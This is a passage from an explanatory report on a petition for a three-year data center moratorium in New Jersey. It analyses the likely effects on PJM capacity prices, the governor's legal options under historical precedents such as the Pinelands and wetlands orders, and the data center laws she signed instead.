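Some of the effect could come sooner, because PJM holds smaller auctions between the main one and the delivery year to adjust for changes in the forecast. The effect could also last beyond the pause, because data centers take two to three years to start operating. A project that had to wait until 2030 might not need power until 2032 or later.

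PJM would also have to take the paused projects out of its forecast. Under its new rules, PJM counts a project as firm if it uses at least 50 megawatts, the developer has committed money, and there is a contract for service, construction or power. A project that met these conditions before the pause might stay in the forecast.

The state can challenge the forecast without a moratorium. PJM now lets state regulators review and comment on the data center demand that utilities report. This review addresses the coalition's request to remove duplicate or doubtful projects, and it could have an effect before the next auction.

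### What a regional price leaves out

Silverman's argument is about regional prices, but a data center also creates local costs. It may need a new substation or a stronger line, which the utility's other customers pay for if the developer does not. A pause would avoid these costs even if the data centers were built in Virginia instead. In July, Sherrill signed a law that makes large data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need. If regulators enforce it well, a pause would save customers less. Bowring says data centers have also raised energy and transmission costs across PJM, and the New Jersey law cannot prevent the costs caused by data centers in other states.

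New Jersey's capacity price could also rise above the rest of the region's again, as it did in 2024/25, when the state paid $53.60 and the rest of the region generally paid $28.92. PJM adds a local charge when power lines limit how much electricity the state can import. A new data center in New Jersey would then raise the local price directly, so stopping it would help more than the regional example suggests.

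New Jersey has had no such price gap since the 2025/26 auction, because the shortage now covers the whole region. The gap would not have returned in July even without the cap. In PJM's simulation of that case, northern Illinois split off at $776.69, while New Jersey stayed at the regional price of $554.72. The possibility of a local split is a reason to watch where data centers are built in the state, but the latest auction shows no sign that one is close.

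A pause may do less to lower bills if it stops data centers that would generate their own power. DataOne plans to run its Vineland site mostly on fuel cells, and PJM's January forecast added no data center demand for the zone that includes Vineland. If the fuel cells work as planned, canceling the project would remove little or no demand from the capacity auction. DataOne's claim that on-site power spares other customers is therefore plausible for capacity costs. But the site would still use gas that other power plants also need, and it could need the grid if its own equipment failed.

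PJM may soon apply a similar principle to the whole region. In July its board proposed that large new customers who were not in the forecast for 2028/29 should either bring their own new capacity or accept cuts in service when power is short. PJM would leave customers who accepted cuts out of the auction. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale power markets, must approve the plan. If it does, and the rule works, new data centers anywhere in the region would add much less to the capacity price, and a pause in New Jersey would save even less.

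### Would the projects move to other PJM states?

If New Jersey paused data center construction, some developers would probably build in other states instead. Those who mainly need land and electricity for AI could choose Pennsylvania, Ohio or Virginia, where the industry is already larger. Developers who need to be close to customers in New York or New Jersey have less choice. Nobody appears to have measured how many of New Jersey's proposed projects fall into each group.

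If a project moves to another PJM state, New Jersey loses most of the benefit of stopping it, because the data center still counts toward the regional forecast and has about the same effect on the capacity price. New Jersey avoids the local costs, noise and water use, but gives up the tax revenue and jobs.

If a data center left PJM, New Jersey's customers would benefit about as much as if it were canceled. Advanced Energy United, a trade group, argued that data centers would avoid the region if PJM forced them to accept service without guaranteed capacity, Utility Dive reported. The group was trying to stop that rule, so it had a reason to exaggerate. Its argument also concerns a rule for the whole region, whereas a developer facing a ban only in New Jersey could build across the Delaware River and stay in PJM.

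But other states may become less welcoming. Virginia's governor, Abigail Spanberger, announced new restrictions on data centers in September, including limits on the kinds of power they can generate on-site. Sherrill said she had been frustrated with Virginia because "they're sucking all the power out of PJM" (Kahn, 2026, *Sherrill*), but she praised Spanberger's approach. The credit rating agency Morningstar DBRS warned in July that restrictions and moratoriums could make data center projects riskier to finance. If lenders agree, a pause in one state could discourage some projects in others.

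### What if several states paused together?

A joint pause could make a real difference to bills, because the monitor attributes nearly all of the added capacity cost to data centers that have not been built. Virginia and Ohio would matter most, because the Dominion and AEP zones together had 89 percent of PJM's data center demand at the 2025 peak. A pause without them would leave developers many other places to build.

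Local resistance to data centers may already be affecting PJM's demand forecast. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, asked PJM in a letter, *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026), to prevent excessive prices in the next auction. It cited stricter vetting of proposed data centers and the "adverse and worsening climate for local approvals" as reasons to be cautious about the demand figures. PJM usually completes its new forecast in February, which would be too late for a December auction.

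This timing has led to a dispute that could affect New Jersey's bills more than a state moratorium would. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that in November, consumer advocates from several states and the market monitor asked PJM to delay the December auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast. They warned that going ahead could cost customers billions of dollars unnecessarily. Bowring wants data centers to contract for their own power plants or buy capacity in a separate auction under 15-year contracts. Either option would remove their demand from the price that households pay in every PJM state, while allowing developers to keep building.

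### Is the grid running short of power?

The petition's concern about strain on the grid is well founded. The last two auctions were the first in PJM's history in which the whole region fell short of its reliability requirement. PJM aims for enough supply that shortages force it to cut off customers no more than once in ten years. For 2028/29 it has a reserve of 14.7 percent, below its target of 20 percent. PJM (2026) said the shortfall does not necessarily mean it will fail to meet demand, but it will have to operate with "slimmer reserves and a greater level of risk."

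New supply is arriving slowly. Utility Dive reported that the July auction attracted only about 525 megawatts from new plants and upgrades, down from 774 in the previous auction. Developers have applied to connect another 220,000 megawatts, but many of those projects may never go ahead. A new gas plant can take five years or more to get running, partly because turbine makers have long backlogs. A three-year pause would give supply some time to catch up, but a large gas plant ordered at the start of the pause would probably not be running before it ended.

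Stopping a data center helps reliability even when it doesn't lower the price. Stopping the 300-megawatt data center in the example would have reduced July's shortfall by about 4 percent. The gain disappears if the project moves to Ohio, because the shortage is regional too. In an emergency, PJM decides where to cut power based on the physical condition of the grid, so New Jersey households could lose service during a shortage that data centers elsewhere helped cause.

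PJM has asked FERC to approve a special auction to fill a capacity shortfall. *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM expects that data center demand could grow by 70,000 megawatts by 2038, and that PJM says the plan will succeed only if states protect their retail customers from the cost.

Data centers could also reduce the strain on the grid by using less power when supply is tightest. Lahvis and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yury Dvorkin and Silverman, who estimated that connecting data centers on flexible terms would save the region $15 billion to $16 billion a year compared with guaranteeing them full service. The estimate comes from a model and depends on data centers cutting back when PJM asks. New Jersey could still require that flexibility from new data centers as a condition of service, without waiting for Virginia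 or Ohio.

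## Could the governor order a three-year pause?

Sherrill could probably order state agencies to stop issuing permits for large data centers, at least for a year or two. Two earlier governors did something similar, though no court decided whether they had the power. It is much less clear that she could stop towns from approving data centers, or stop construction that already has its permits. The Legislature could do all of this for three years.

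| Legal route | What it could stop | How long | What a court would ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to state agencies | New state permits | Up to 18 months in the two closest precedents | Can a governor withhold permits that the Legislature told agencies to issue? |
| Emergency powers | Possibly town approvals and private construction too | As long as the emergency lasts | Is there a real emergency, and does the pause fit it? |
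| Act of the Legislature | All approvals and new construction | Whatever the law sets | Is the law rational, and does it take property without payment? |

By late November Sherrill had signed 28 executive orders, none of them about data centers, according to the State of New Jersey's official list.

### The petition's model

The petition asks Sherrill to follow her Executive Order No. 7, which she signed on January 23, 2026, three days after taking office. The order barred state agencies from proposing or adopting rules for 90 days without her permission. Agency heads had until February 2 to list any pending rules whose delay would endanger the public, disrupt essential work, break a legal deadline or cost the state federal money. Sherrill could then let those rules go ahead.

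The State of New Jersey's *Executive Order No. 7* applies only to executive branch departments, boards and commissions. Sherrill can tell them to stop writing rules because she supervises them, but she does not supervise developers or town planning boards. She also wrote that the order gives regulated businesses no legal rights and that nobody can use it to challenge a permit. A data center pause, by contrast, would directly affect what private companies can do with their land.

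Order No. 7 also had a different purpose. Sherrill wanted to keep regulations from hindering business growth, and in her announcement she promised "breaking down red tape." The petition calls for new statewide standards, which agencies would normally adopt as rules, and the order put that kind of work on hold. It shows that a governor can pause something while she reviews it, but it is a weak legal precedent for stopping construction.

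The coalition's May letter, published by Food & Water Watch, cites better precedents in orders by Governors Brendan Byrne, Thomas Kean, Jim Florio and Christie Whitman. Florio told the DEP in 1990 to stop approving solid waste plans until a task force's recommendations took effect. In 2000, Whitman limited approvals of wastewater plans until the state replaced its planning rules. The orders by Byrne and Kean are closer to the proposed moratorium because they stopped a lot of private building.

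### Byrne's halt in the Pinelands

In 1978 Congress created the Pinelands National Reserve, covering about a million acres, and left the planning to New Jersey. That December the U.S. interior secretary asked Byrne to set up a planning body. Byrne did so in Executive Order No. 71, signed on February 8, 1979, and printed in the New Jersey Legislature's *Acts of the Second Annual Session* (1979). He justified quick action by pointing to about 2,100 "random and scattered" housing units approved in the region during 1978.

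Byrne barred state agencies from making a final decision on any application, new or pending, for a permit, license or funding for construction in the Pinelands. A builder could get an exemption by showing a compelling public need or extraordinary hardship or, outside the most protected area, by showing that the project fit the order's goals. Two-thirds of the new planning commission had to agree, and it could not exempt a project that might substantially harm the region's natural resources. The halt would last until the Legislature passed a consistent law, the interior secretary approved a plan, or 18 months went by, whichever came first.

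Governor Byrne only "requested and encouraged" towns to act consistently with his goals. In *Orleans Builders & Developers v. Byrne*, an appeals court confirmed that his order covered only agencies under the governor's authority and did not affect local permits (Furman, 1982).

The New Jersey Builders Association sued eight days after Byrne signed the order, arguing that he had no power to limit construction in the region. The Supreme Court of New Jersey took the case before the appeals court had heard it, reasoning that if the order was unconstitutional, builders would suffer more the longer they waited for a ruling. But the Legislature then passed the Pinelands Protection Act, which took effect on June 28 and ended the order. In *New Jersey Builders Association v. Byrne* (1979), all seven justices agreed to dismiss the case as moot, adding, "We express no view as to the validity of the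 Order."

Byrne's own halt lasted 140 days. The Legislature replaced it with a broader one that also covered county and town permits and lasted until the region's management plan took effect on January 14, 1981. Together, the two halts lasted about 23 months, while the petition asks Sherrill for a 36-month pause.

Byrne also had federal support that Sherrill would not have. A federal law called for a plan for the Pinelands, and a federal official had asked him to start on it. His halt covered one mapped region, while hers would apply to one industry across the whole state.

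### Kean's halt in the wetlands

Kean, a Republican, acted after the Legislature failed to pass a wetlands law he could accept. His Executive Order No. 175 (State of New Jersey, 1987) states that about 300,000 acres of freshwater wetlands had no comprehensive state regulation. On June 8, 1987, he told state agencies to stop issuing permits for development there. According to the coalition's letter, the halt would last until the Legislature adequately protected the wetlands, or for 18 months.

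Carter (1987) reported in the Star-Ledger article *Court upholds Kean ban on wetlands developers* that the order affected about 500 projects. Builders asked an appeals court to suspend it immediately. Their lawyer, Stewart Hutt, called the order a "gross abuse of executive power." He also said the state's wetlands maps could be wrong by a quarter of a mile, so even builders with no wetlands would have to wait while the state checked. Mary Jacobson, a deputy attorney general, replied that the state constitution and statutes gave Kean the authority, and that New Jersey could not get the wetlands back once builders destroyed them.

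On June 19 three judges refused to suspend the order and gave no reasons. Their ruling let the order stay in force while the case went on but did not decide whether the order was legal, so the Star-Ledger's headline overstated the ruling. The builders immediately appealed to the state's highest court, which agreed to consider the following Tuesday whether to take the case.

Meanwhile, the Senate amended a wetlands bill on June 25 (New Jersey Legislature, 1987), and Kean signed the Freshwater Wetlands Protection Act 23 days after his order, on July 1.

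Byrne and Kean both quickly got the laws they wanted, so their orders are good evidence that a pause can push the Legislature to act. But the orders offer little evidence that a governor can keep a pause going for three years if the Legislature does nothing, since both governors set a limit of 18 months.

### Has New Jersey really had 16 moratoriums?

Jeff Tittel, a former director of the New Jersey Sierra Club, argues that Sherrill would be following a long tradition by ordering a pause. In *New Jersey's history of moratoriums*, Tittel (2026) counts at least 16 environmental moratoriums under 10 governors since 1960 and writes that Chris Christie was the only governor in that period who did not impose one.

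Tittel credits 11 governors by name, so the numbers don't quite match. His list also includes several actions that weren't moratoriums. Robert Meyner supported the campaign against an airport in the Great Swamp, Kean signed a law against steel-jaw traps, and Phil Murphy's ban on single-use plastics has no end date. Others are real pauses, but the Legislature imposed some of them, so those are little evidence of what a governor can do alone.

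Tittel dates the Pinelands halt to 1978, a year too early. Byrne set up a committee to plan for the region in 1977, according to Rutgers' *Governor Brendan T. Byrne and the New Jersey Pinelands*, but did not stop state permits until February 1979. Tittel also credits Florio with a moratorium on new garbage incinerators, but the state's list of Florio's orders describes the 1990 order only as creating a solid waste task force. The freeze on waste plans could still have blocked incinerators, so Tittel may be right about its effect.

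The oldest order on the list is the most awkward for supporters. Tittel writes that Governor Richard Hughes issued an emergency order in 1962 to stop building on sand dunes along the shore, and that a court struck it down. He does not name the court, explain its reasoning, or give dates that would show how long the order lasted.

Official records don't settle the matter. A partial State of New Jersey list of Hughes's orders includes none about dunes. The State of New Jersey's *Governor Richard J. Hughes' Executive Orders 1 through 5* covers June to December 1962. A major storm wrecked much of the shore that March, so Hughes could have issued an emergency order soon afterward, before he began numbering his orders. Tittel says the Coastal Area Facility Review Act later replaced the order, but the Legislature did not pass that law until 1973. If Tittel is right about the court, Hughes's order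 shows that judges will sometimes stop a governor. Without the text of the ruling, it is unclear whether its reasoning would apply to data centers.

Tittel also credits Kean with a moratorium on new nuclear plants until the country found a way to store nuclear waste. Sherrill signed a law lifting it in April 2026, Kahn reported, though the country still has no permanent storage site. The coalition's open-ended pause could also last a long time because its end would depend on someone else. The petition avoids that risk by setting a fixed term.

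### Withholding state permits

Sherrill's strongest option is to have the DEP withhold permits. Large data centers almost always have backup generators, which need air permits, and a center with large wells of its own also needs a water permit. Withholding these permits could stop most large projects, even in towns that want them. New York's governor chose this method for her one-year pause, according to the law firm Linklaters.

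The method would miss some projects. A developer could avoid the water permit by buying city water, and perhaps the air permit by using fuel cells without backup generators. A developer could also put up the building first and apply for the generator permit later, hoping that the pause would end in time.

Sherrill could do less through the BPU, because it regulates utilities, not builders. It might let utilities delay connecting large new customers, but utilities generally have a duty to serve people who ask for power. The BPU's commissioners serve fixed terms, so Sherrill cannot direct their votes as easily as she can direct the head of the DEP. Vineland gets its electricity from a city-owned utility that is largely outside the BPU's control, and a data center that makes its own power might barely need a utility.

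A developer who challenged a freeze on DEP permits would probably argue that Sherrill was rewriting the law. The Legislature decided what an applicant must do to get an air permit, and it did not include a three-year wait. For several kinds of construction permit, state law also gives the DEP 90 days to decide and treats an application as approved if the DEP misses that deadline. A governor cannot cancel the deadline with an ordinary executive order.

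The state would answer that the constitution puts executive departments under the governor's supervision, and that the DEP needs time to learn what a new kind of facility does to air and water. This argument is much stronger for a one-year pause than for a three-year one. It would also be stronger if the DEP were visibly writing new standards, because a court could then see the pause as part of the agency's job.

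Developers might also object that the freeze amounts to a new regulation, which agencies can't normally adopt without public notice and comment. Builders made this argument after the head of the DEP told his staff in 1996 to apply their policies consistently with the state's development plan. An appeals court rejected the challenge in 1997 and treated the instruction as an "intra-agency statement," according to the law firm Riker Danzig. Stopping permits entirely goes well beyond that instruction, so the case would give the DEP only limited protection. Sherrill could reduce the risk by issuing the freeze herself, because the state rulemaking law's definition of an agency, which she quoted in Order No. 7, excludes the governor's office.

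### Using emergency powers

The coalition's letter urges Sherrill to use her emergency powers. On her first day in office, she declared two electricity emergencies, one over the cost of power and one over its supply. The letter quotes her as recognizing that data centers are "a significant driver" of the affordability crisis. By late November, she had signed no order ending either.

Emergency powers can apply to people who don't work for the governor. Murphy used them to close private businesses across the state during the Covid pandemic. A similar order might stop town approvals and private construction, which Byrne and Kean never tried to do.

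The main emergency statute dates from 1942. Kean used it in April 1987 during floods that he said were too large for ordinary town services to handle. He set no end date but lifted the emergency two days later. Three of the emergencies Sherrill declared in 2026 each lasted about four days or less. Data centers pose a very different problem because they raise costs and use resources over many years.

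A problem that develops slowly can still qualify as an emergency. In *Worthington v. Fauver* (1982), New Jersey's highest court let Governor Byrne use the 1942 law to put state prisoners in county jails because the prisons were overcrowded. The court asked whether his measures were rationally related to protecting the public and closely tailored to the size of the emergency. In *County of Gloucester v. State* (1993), it ruled that the state could not keep relying on these powers after more than a decade of overcrowding. A three-year pause would be far shorter, but Sherrill would be ordering all three years at the start instead of extending the pause as conditions required.

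It is harder to say whether a pause fits the emergency Governor Sherrill declared. A developer challenging the pause in court would argue that stopping construction in New Jersey alone would probably do little to lower electricity bills. Sherrill also declared the supply emergency to speed up power plant construction, so a developer offering to build its own plant could claim to be helping.

The state could reply that the regional grid is short of power, that local grid upgrades cost money too, and that an emergency measure doesn't have to solve the whole problem. Courts often defer to governors on such judgments. But the petition's concerns about the aquifer, noise and PFAS have little to do with an electricity emergency, so Sherrill would probably need separate findings to rely on them.

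A narrower energy law let a governor declare an energy emergency for up to six months if the energy commissioner found a present or impending shortage that endangered the public, according to the New Jersey Legislature's published text. Governor Byrne used it in June 1979 to respond to a looming shortage of motor fuel. Under that limit, a three-year pause would take six declarations in a row, each with its own evidence of a shortage.

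### Would the state owe developers money?

The U.S. Constitution requires governments to pay when they take private property, and a regulation can count as a taking if it restricts the property's use severely enough. Developers would almost certainly argue that the pause was a taking, but most would have trouble winning.

The best New Jersey guide is the Orleans case, which grew out of Byrne's halt. Orleans Builders had town approval for 1,523 homes in Evesham Township, in Burlington County, and had built 568 of them when Byrne signed his order. It needed state sewer permits to continue on at least two sections of the site. The DEP refused to consider the permit applications until Orleans got an exemption, which the Pinelands Commission eventually denied. Orleans argued that it deserved compensation for about two years of delay.

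Furman wrote that an owner generally has no claim unless a regulation removes all or substantially all of the beneficial use of the whole property. He added that the government doesn't owe compensation for a temporary freeze that allows exemptions and prevents piecemeal development during a limited period of study and planning. The judges dismissed the appeal without a trial on compensation, so Furman's statements were guiding principles more than a final ruling on what Orleans had lost.

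A data center pause would fit much of this description. It would be temporary, the state would be studying the industry, and an owner could usually build something else, such as a warehouse, in the meantime. But unlike Byrne's order, the petition has no exemptions for hardship or public need. Adding them would make a pause easier to defend.

The reason for the pause could matter too. Furman distinguished Byrne's Pinelands halt, which prevented floods and water pollution, from an earlier case in which a landowner deserved payment because a town had reserved his land for a year as a possible park. A pause that protects an aquifer looks like the Pinelands halt. If the main purpose were to lower other people's electricity bills, a developer could argue that it was paying for a public benefit.

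The law has also changed since 1982. In 1987 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that governments must pay for a taking even if it is only temporary. In 2002 it held that a 32-month building moratorium around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking (Evans, 2002, *Lake Tahoe Ripples Reach New Jersey*). The planners there had also wanted time for environmental studies. But the justices suggested that courts should be especially skeptical of any moratorium longer than a year, and the petition's pause would last four months longer than the one at Lake Tahoe.

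New Jersey's highest court has accepted even permanent limits on building, ruling in 1991 that the Pinelands land-use rules were not an unconstitutional taking, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Gardner v. New Jersey Pinelands Comm'n* (1991). The state is probably more likely to lose an unusual individual case, such as one brought by a developer with land useful only for a data center or a half-finished building it can't adapt.

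### Projects that already have approval

Orleans also argued that its town approval gave it a right to finish the development. Furman called this claim "groundless." A builder with town approval still has to meet stricter state standards adopted later, even if it has already spent a lot of money. Sherrill could therefore withhold a DEP permit from a data center that a planning board had already approved.

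Byrne stopped agencies from acting on pending and future applications, but he did not stop builders who already had all their permits. To do that, Sherrill would have to suspend permits that companies had lawfully obtained and relied on, and those companies would have a much stronger case in court than applicants still waiting for permits.

The petition is inconsistent about what the moratorium would cover. Its opening demand covers the "approval and construction" of large data centers, but where the Pinelands Preservation Alliance cites Order No. 7, it refers to a moratorium on "data center proposals." Pausing proposals is close to what Byrne did, but pausing construction would probably require emergency powers or a new law, and a decision about who pays for idle building sites.

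### What the Legislature could do

A law would avoid most of these problems. The Legislature gives towns their zoning powers, so it can suspend them for data centers. It used this power in the Pinelands in 1979, when it stopped town and county permits as well as state ones. It could also choose a size threshold, set rules for half-built projects and create a hardship exemption. Courts would presume the law valid, and a developer would have to show that it was irrational, took property without payment or violated some other constitutional right.

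A law would also weaken developers' common objection that one more project would do little harm by itself. Orleans made this argument, noting that it wanted to build on only 33.5 acres of a million-acre region. Furman rejected it because many small exemptions could add up and defeat the purpose of the Pinelands law. If a data center law stated that its purpose was to address cumulative water and energy use, judges would have a reason to do the same.

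When the coalition wrote to Sherrill in May, none of the data center bills in the Legislature included a moratorium. On June 18, lawmakers introduced A5294, which would set statewide rules for siting, energy, water and environmental effects. The bill went to the Assembly's science and technology committee, according to FastDemocracy's *Responsible Data Center Development and Resource Protection Act* (2026). Its official summary does not mention a pause, but the bill covers much of what the petition wants the state to work out during the three years.

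A moratorium bill, A5482, followed in September and would pause data centers over 10 megawatts for six months, Kahn reported. The threshold is low enough to cover some fairly ordinary data centers. Six months is a sixth of the petition's term and leaves little time for a regional water study, but it might be enough to finish a bill like A5294 if lawmakers already agreed on most of it.

Neither bill appears to have had a publicly reported vote by early December. Both can remain pending until the two-year session ends in January 2028. To become law, a bill needs a majority in both houses and Sherrill's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override her veto. She opposes a statewide moratorium, so supporters would have to change her mind or win enough votes to override her.

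Congress could override a state pause, since federal law takes priority. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws called for federal legislation to displace many of them, but not those on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. A New Jersey pause that relied on air permits or zoning would also be easier to defend legally than one that interfered with the interstate power market, which federal regulators oversee. In June, New Jersey Representative Frank Pallone backed a national moratorium on AI data centers, The Jersey Vindicator reported.

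## What has the governor done instead, and why?

On May 27, 2026, two weeks after the coalition's letter, Sherrill announced a four-part plan to regulate data centers without stopping them. She wanted them to pay for the energy they use, report their energy and water use, invest in the towns that host them, and create well-paid union jobs. By August 27 she had "delivered on all four pillars," according to *Governor Sherrill Delivers All Four Pillars of Data Center Plan* (New Jersey Governor's Office, 2026).

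Only two of the four parts are laws that she signed. The community part is guidance, and the labor part relies on a law that her predecessor, Phil Murphy, signed on the day he left office.

| Part | Measure | Who it covers | Who enforces it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for energy | S731/A796, signed July 7, 2026 | Large data centers; the BPU will set the threshold at 50 MW or lower | BPU, through the utilities | Loss of deposits, plus any penalties in each utility's rates |
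| Reporting | S3379/A4096, signed August 27, 2026 | Nearly all data centers | BPU | None specified, as far as is known |
| Community investment | State guidance, August 25, 2026 | Towns that choose to negotiate | The town | Whatever the contract says |
| Union jobs | S4928, signed by Murphy January 20, 2026 | Projects of at least 5 MW begun since March 1, 2026 | State labor department | Liability for unpaid wages |

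### Paying for energy

The July law requires the BPU to treat large data centers as a separate class of electricity customer with their own rates. The BPU will decide what counts as large, but it can't set the threshold above 50 megawatts. Buildings on the same site count together, so a developer can't avoid the rules by splitting a 60-megawatt project into three. An average PSE&G data center, at about ten megawatts, wouldn't be covered unless the BPU set the threshold much lower than 50.

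Under the New Jersey Legislature's *Assembly, No. 796* (2026), a new large data center will have to:

- guarantee payment for at least 85 percent of the electricity it requests, normally for ten years;
- post a deposit or other security in case it closes or uses less than expected;
- pay for the utility's studies of its connection;
- disclose similar requests it has made to other utilities;
- commit to some flexibility, such as using less power in an emergency.

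Under the first rule, a company that asks for 100 megawatts and uses 40 still pays for 85. Without the rule, households could pay for a substation that the company asked for but didn't need. The disclosure rule helps with the coalition's complaint about duplicate projects in PJM's forecasts. Utilities must also cut off large data centers before homes when the grid is short of power.

A data center can also pay other customers to use less power at peak times, for example by buying them batteries, and count the reduction against its own capacity obligation. The New Jersey Governor's Office calls this the first program of its kind.

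Sherrill's office overstated one part of the law when it announced in August that the law "requires data centers to bring their own clean energy." The law only requires the BPU to "incentivize" them to do so, partly by connecting those that do before others. New Jersey LCV, an environmental group that supports the law, was still asking in September for legislation to make new clean energy mandatory.

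The law could also lead to disputes over shared costs. One clause assigns data centers all the costs "attributable" to them, while another protects other customers from grid costs that result "entirely or nearly entirely" from serving large data centers. If a new power line serves both a data center and a growing suburb, the BPU will have to decide how much each should pay.

The new rates may not apply until 2028. The BPU has until July 2027 to write its standards, utilities then get 180 days to propose rates, and the BPU has to approve them. Data centers that utilities approve in the meantime will generally come under the new rates too. Those approved before July 7, 2026, are exempt from the payment guarantee and the deposit, but only for the megawatts already approved.

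A pause would therefore add little protection against the local grid costs that the law covers. But the law applies to "electric public utilities," and Vineland's city-owned utility is largely outside the BPU's control, so the law probably doesn't cover the one data center that the petition names.

Sherrill signed two other energy laws that day. One requires utilities to get state approval before building "supplemental" transmission projects, which they had been building without it. These projects accounted for $14.7 billion, or 79 percent, of what New Jersey customers paid for transmission from 2008 to 2025, according to her office. Her office also says her actions will save customers more than $1 billion a year, but that figure covers six months of energy policy, not just the data center law.

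### Reporting energy and water use

The August law applies to data centers of every size, except those that health care providers run mainly for themselves. Every six months, the owner or operator must tell the BPU how much energy the center uses, how much of that goes to cooling and how much to computers, what power equipment is on-site, and where its water comes from. The BPU must publish each report within 30 days, according to *New Jersey Enacts Water and Energy Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (McKillop and McGowan, 2026).

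The final law also requires each center to report its peak daily water use. The original bill, the New Jersey Legislature's *Senate, No. 3379* (2026), required only the total, which would not show heavy use on the hottest days.

Critics complained that some of the information will stay secret. Data centers that receive state subsidies must report extra efficiency measures, which the BPU can publish only as combined figures for at least five centers. But two of these measures are simple ratios. Under the original bill's definitions, for example, "water usage effectiveness" is a center's total water use divided by the energy its computers use. Both numbers are in the public reports, so anyone could calculate the ratio.

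The lack of enforcement is a more serious weakness. The activist Ben Dziobek objected that companies submit their own figures without an independent audit and that the law does not limit how much they use (Knapp, 2026, *Sherrill acts on data centers. Critics want more*). The original bill had no fine for failing to report or reporting false numbers, and McKillop and McGowan mention none in the final law.

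Honest reports could still help regulators. A company in DataOne's position would have to list its generators and their permits, and someone at the DEP would then need to compare that list with the agency's own records.

Data centers that had been running for at least a year had to file their first reports by November 27, and newer ones have until late February 2027. Because the BPU has 30 days to post each report, some of the first ones may not be public until late December. The requirement lasts three years, after which the BPU can make it permanent.

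### Investment in host communities

A community benefits agreement is a contract in which a developer promises money or other benefits to the town where it builds. In May, Sherrill promised "strong Statewide standards" for these agreements. The Department of Community Affairs then issued Local Finance Notice 2026-13, which gives advice but sets no binding standards. Towns have no legal duty to seek an agreement, and the department encourages but doesn't require public hearings on these agreements.

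The advice is for towns to negotiate noise limits at the property line, efficient water use, and public monitoring of air and groundwater. A developer might also pay for a fire station, school programs or a park. An agreement could give a town many of the protections the petitioners want, but only at one site.

The New Jersey Economic Development Authority (NJEDA), the state agency that runs business incentives, offers to help towns understand a developer's power requests, water projections and tax estimates, according to its *Comprehensive Plan on Data Centers*. This offer is Sherrill's most direct answer to the petition's complaint that local officials lack expertise. But NJEDA describes much of the help as background and general guidance, so a town would still need its own engineers and lawyers.

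The agency's examples from other states are mixed. In Cedar Rapids, Iowa, Google pays about $350,000 to $400,000 a year per building into a community fund, but it gets a property tax exemption of about 70 percent for 20 years. El Paso, Texas, gave Meta an 80 percent city tax break for 35 years. When opposition grew, the city council considered ending the deal but decided against it, which NJEDA presents as a warning about how hard such agreements are to undo. There is little other evidence. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, found only eight signed data center agreements nationwide, and only one was fully public.

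A town has the most bargaining power when the developer needs something from it, such as a redevelopment plan or a tax exemption. If the zoning already permits the project, the developer has much less reason to offer a new community center. The town can still pass an ordinance that requires developers to pay their share of the cost of the roads, drains, and water and sewer lines their projects need.

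The Alliance wants to restrict the redevelopment route, but that route also gives towns some of their best chances to bargain.

### Union jobs

Sherrill says her administration has made sure that data centers use "good union labor." But the law lets contractors hire nonunion workers. It requires them to pay the prevailing wage, a minimum rate for public construction work, which the state sets based on union contracts.

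The Legislature finished work on the bill, S4928, on January 12, according to FastDemocracy's *Requires payment of prevailing wage for certain data center construction* (2025). Murphy signed it on January 20, according to the law firm Lindabury's *New Jersey Employment Law Update for 2026*. Sherrill's contribution was to explain the law to towns in the August guidance.

Contractors must register with the state, submit certified payrolls, and cover any wages that their subcontractors fail to pay. If the state has barred a contractor from public work, it can also bar that contractor from data center projects. On projects of 25 megawatts or more, the state encourages but does not require developers to sign a project labor agreement, which sets terms with the unions for the whole job.

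The wage rule covers construction and repair work, not the permanent jobs inside a data center. It also came too late for the first phase of the Vineland project, where construction began in early 2025.

### The end of the AI tax credits

Sherrill ended a $500 million tax credit program for AI companies. The state had already awarded half of the credits, and she canceled the remaining $250 million. News reports give different figures because Kahn cited the size of the whole program, while Hayes cited only the credits she canceled.

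Murphy's administration created the program in 2024 to attract AI companies and large AI data centers. A company had to invest at least $100 million and create at least 100 jobs. NJEDA's *Next New Jersey Program* gives the formula, under which a company received the smallest of three amounts:

- 0.1 percent of its investment multiplied by the number of new jobs;
- 25 percent of its investment;
- $250 million.

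A company that invested $1 billion and created 100 jobs could therefore get $100 million, or $1 million per job. Data centers need a lot of expensive equipment but few workers, so the formula suited them well.

The first $250 million went to a planned data center in Union County, according to Insider NJ's *Legislators Propose to End Tax Credit Incentive Program for AI Data Centers*. The recipient was CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI.

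Legislators then voted to close the program, by 74 to 4 in the Assembly (Seewald, 2026, *Legislature votes to eliminate $250 million in AI data center tax credits*). On August 27, Sherrill signed the bill, S4390/A5165, which lowered the program's limit from $500 million to $250 million. CoreWeave's award had already used up that amount, so NJEDA stopped taking applications.

The repeal did not change CoreWeave's award. In *Cutting Off Data Center Subsidies Is the Right Move for New Jersey* (2026), Peter Chen, an analyst at the think tank New Jersey Policy Perspective, supported the bill but told legislators it came "too late" for that money. The coalition had asked for an end to state subsidies, and it mostly got one. Towns can still offer data centers property tax exemptions, and the August guidance explains how.

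### Why she refuses a moratorium

Sherrill gave her fullest explanation in a September interview with Politico, which Kahn reported. She mainly argued that data centers are probably wrong for some towns, but that "there are other towns where it probably makes sense."

Local choice makes sense for noise, traffic and the look of a neighborhood, but less so for an aquifer or power grid that many towns share. Sherrill also spoke of towns that "want a moratorium," but the state's limits on local moratoriums would push most of them toward a ban instead.

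Her second argument is that New Jersey needs action more than research. Her spokesperson, Darwin Pham, told Hayes that she acted "instead of doing a three-year study" because communities need action now. She did move quickly, going from a plan to two new laws and the guidance in three months. But the petition asks for a pause and statewide standards as well as a study, and a pause would not have stopped her from signing either law. The BPU also still has to write the electricity rules, so some of the work she describes as finished has only begun.

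She also believes that government can bargain with the industry. A developer might offer to invest in a town's schools or build a community center, she told Politico, and the town could decide whether the offer was good enough. A statewide pause would take that choice away from towns for three years. It might also put them in a better position to bargain afterward, because the rules would be clearer and officials better informed.

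She also has economic goals. Her office says the plan should position New Jersey "to be a leader in AI innovation," which would be harder if the state stopped approving large data centers.

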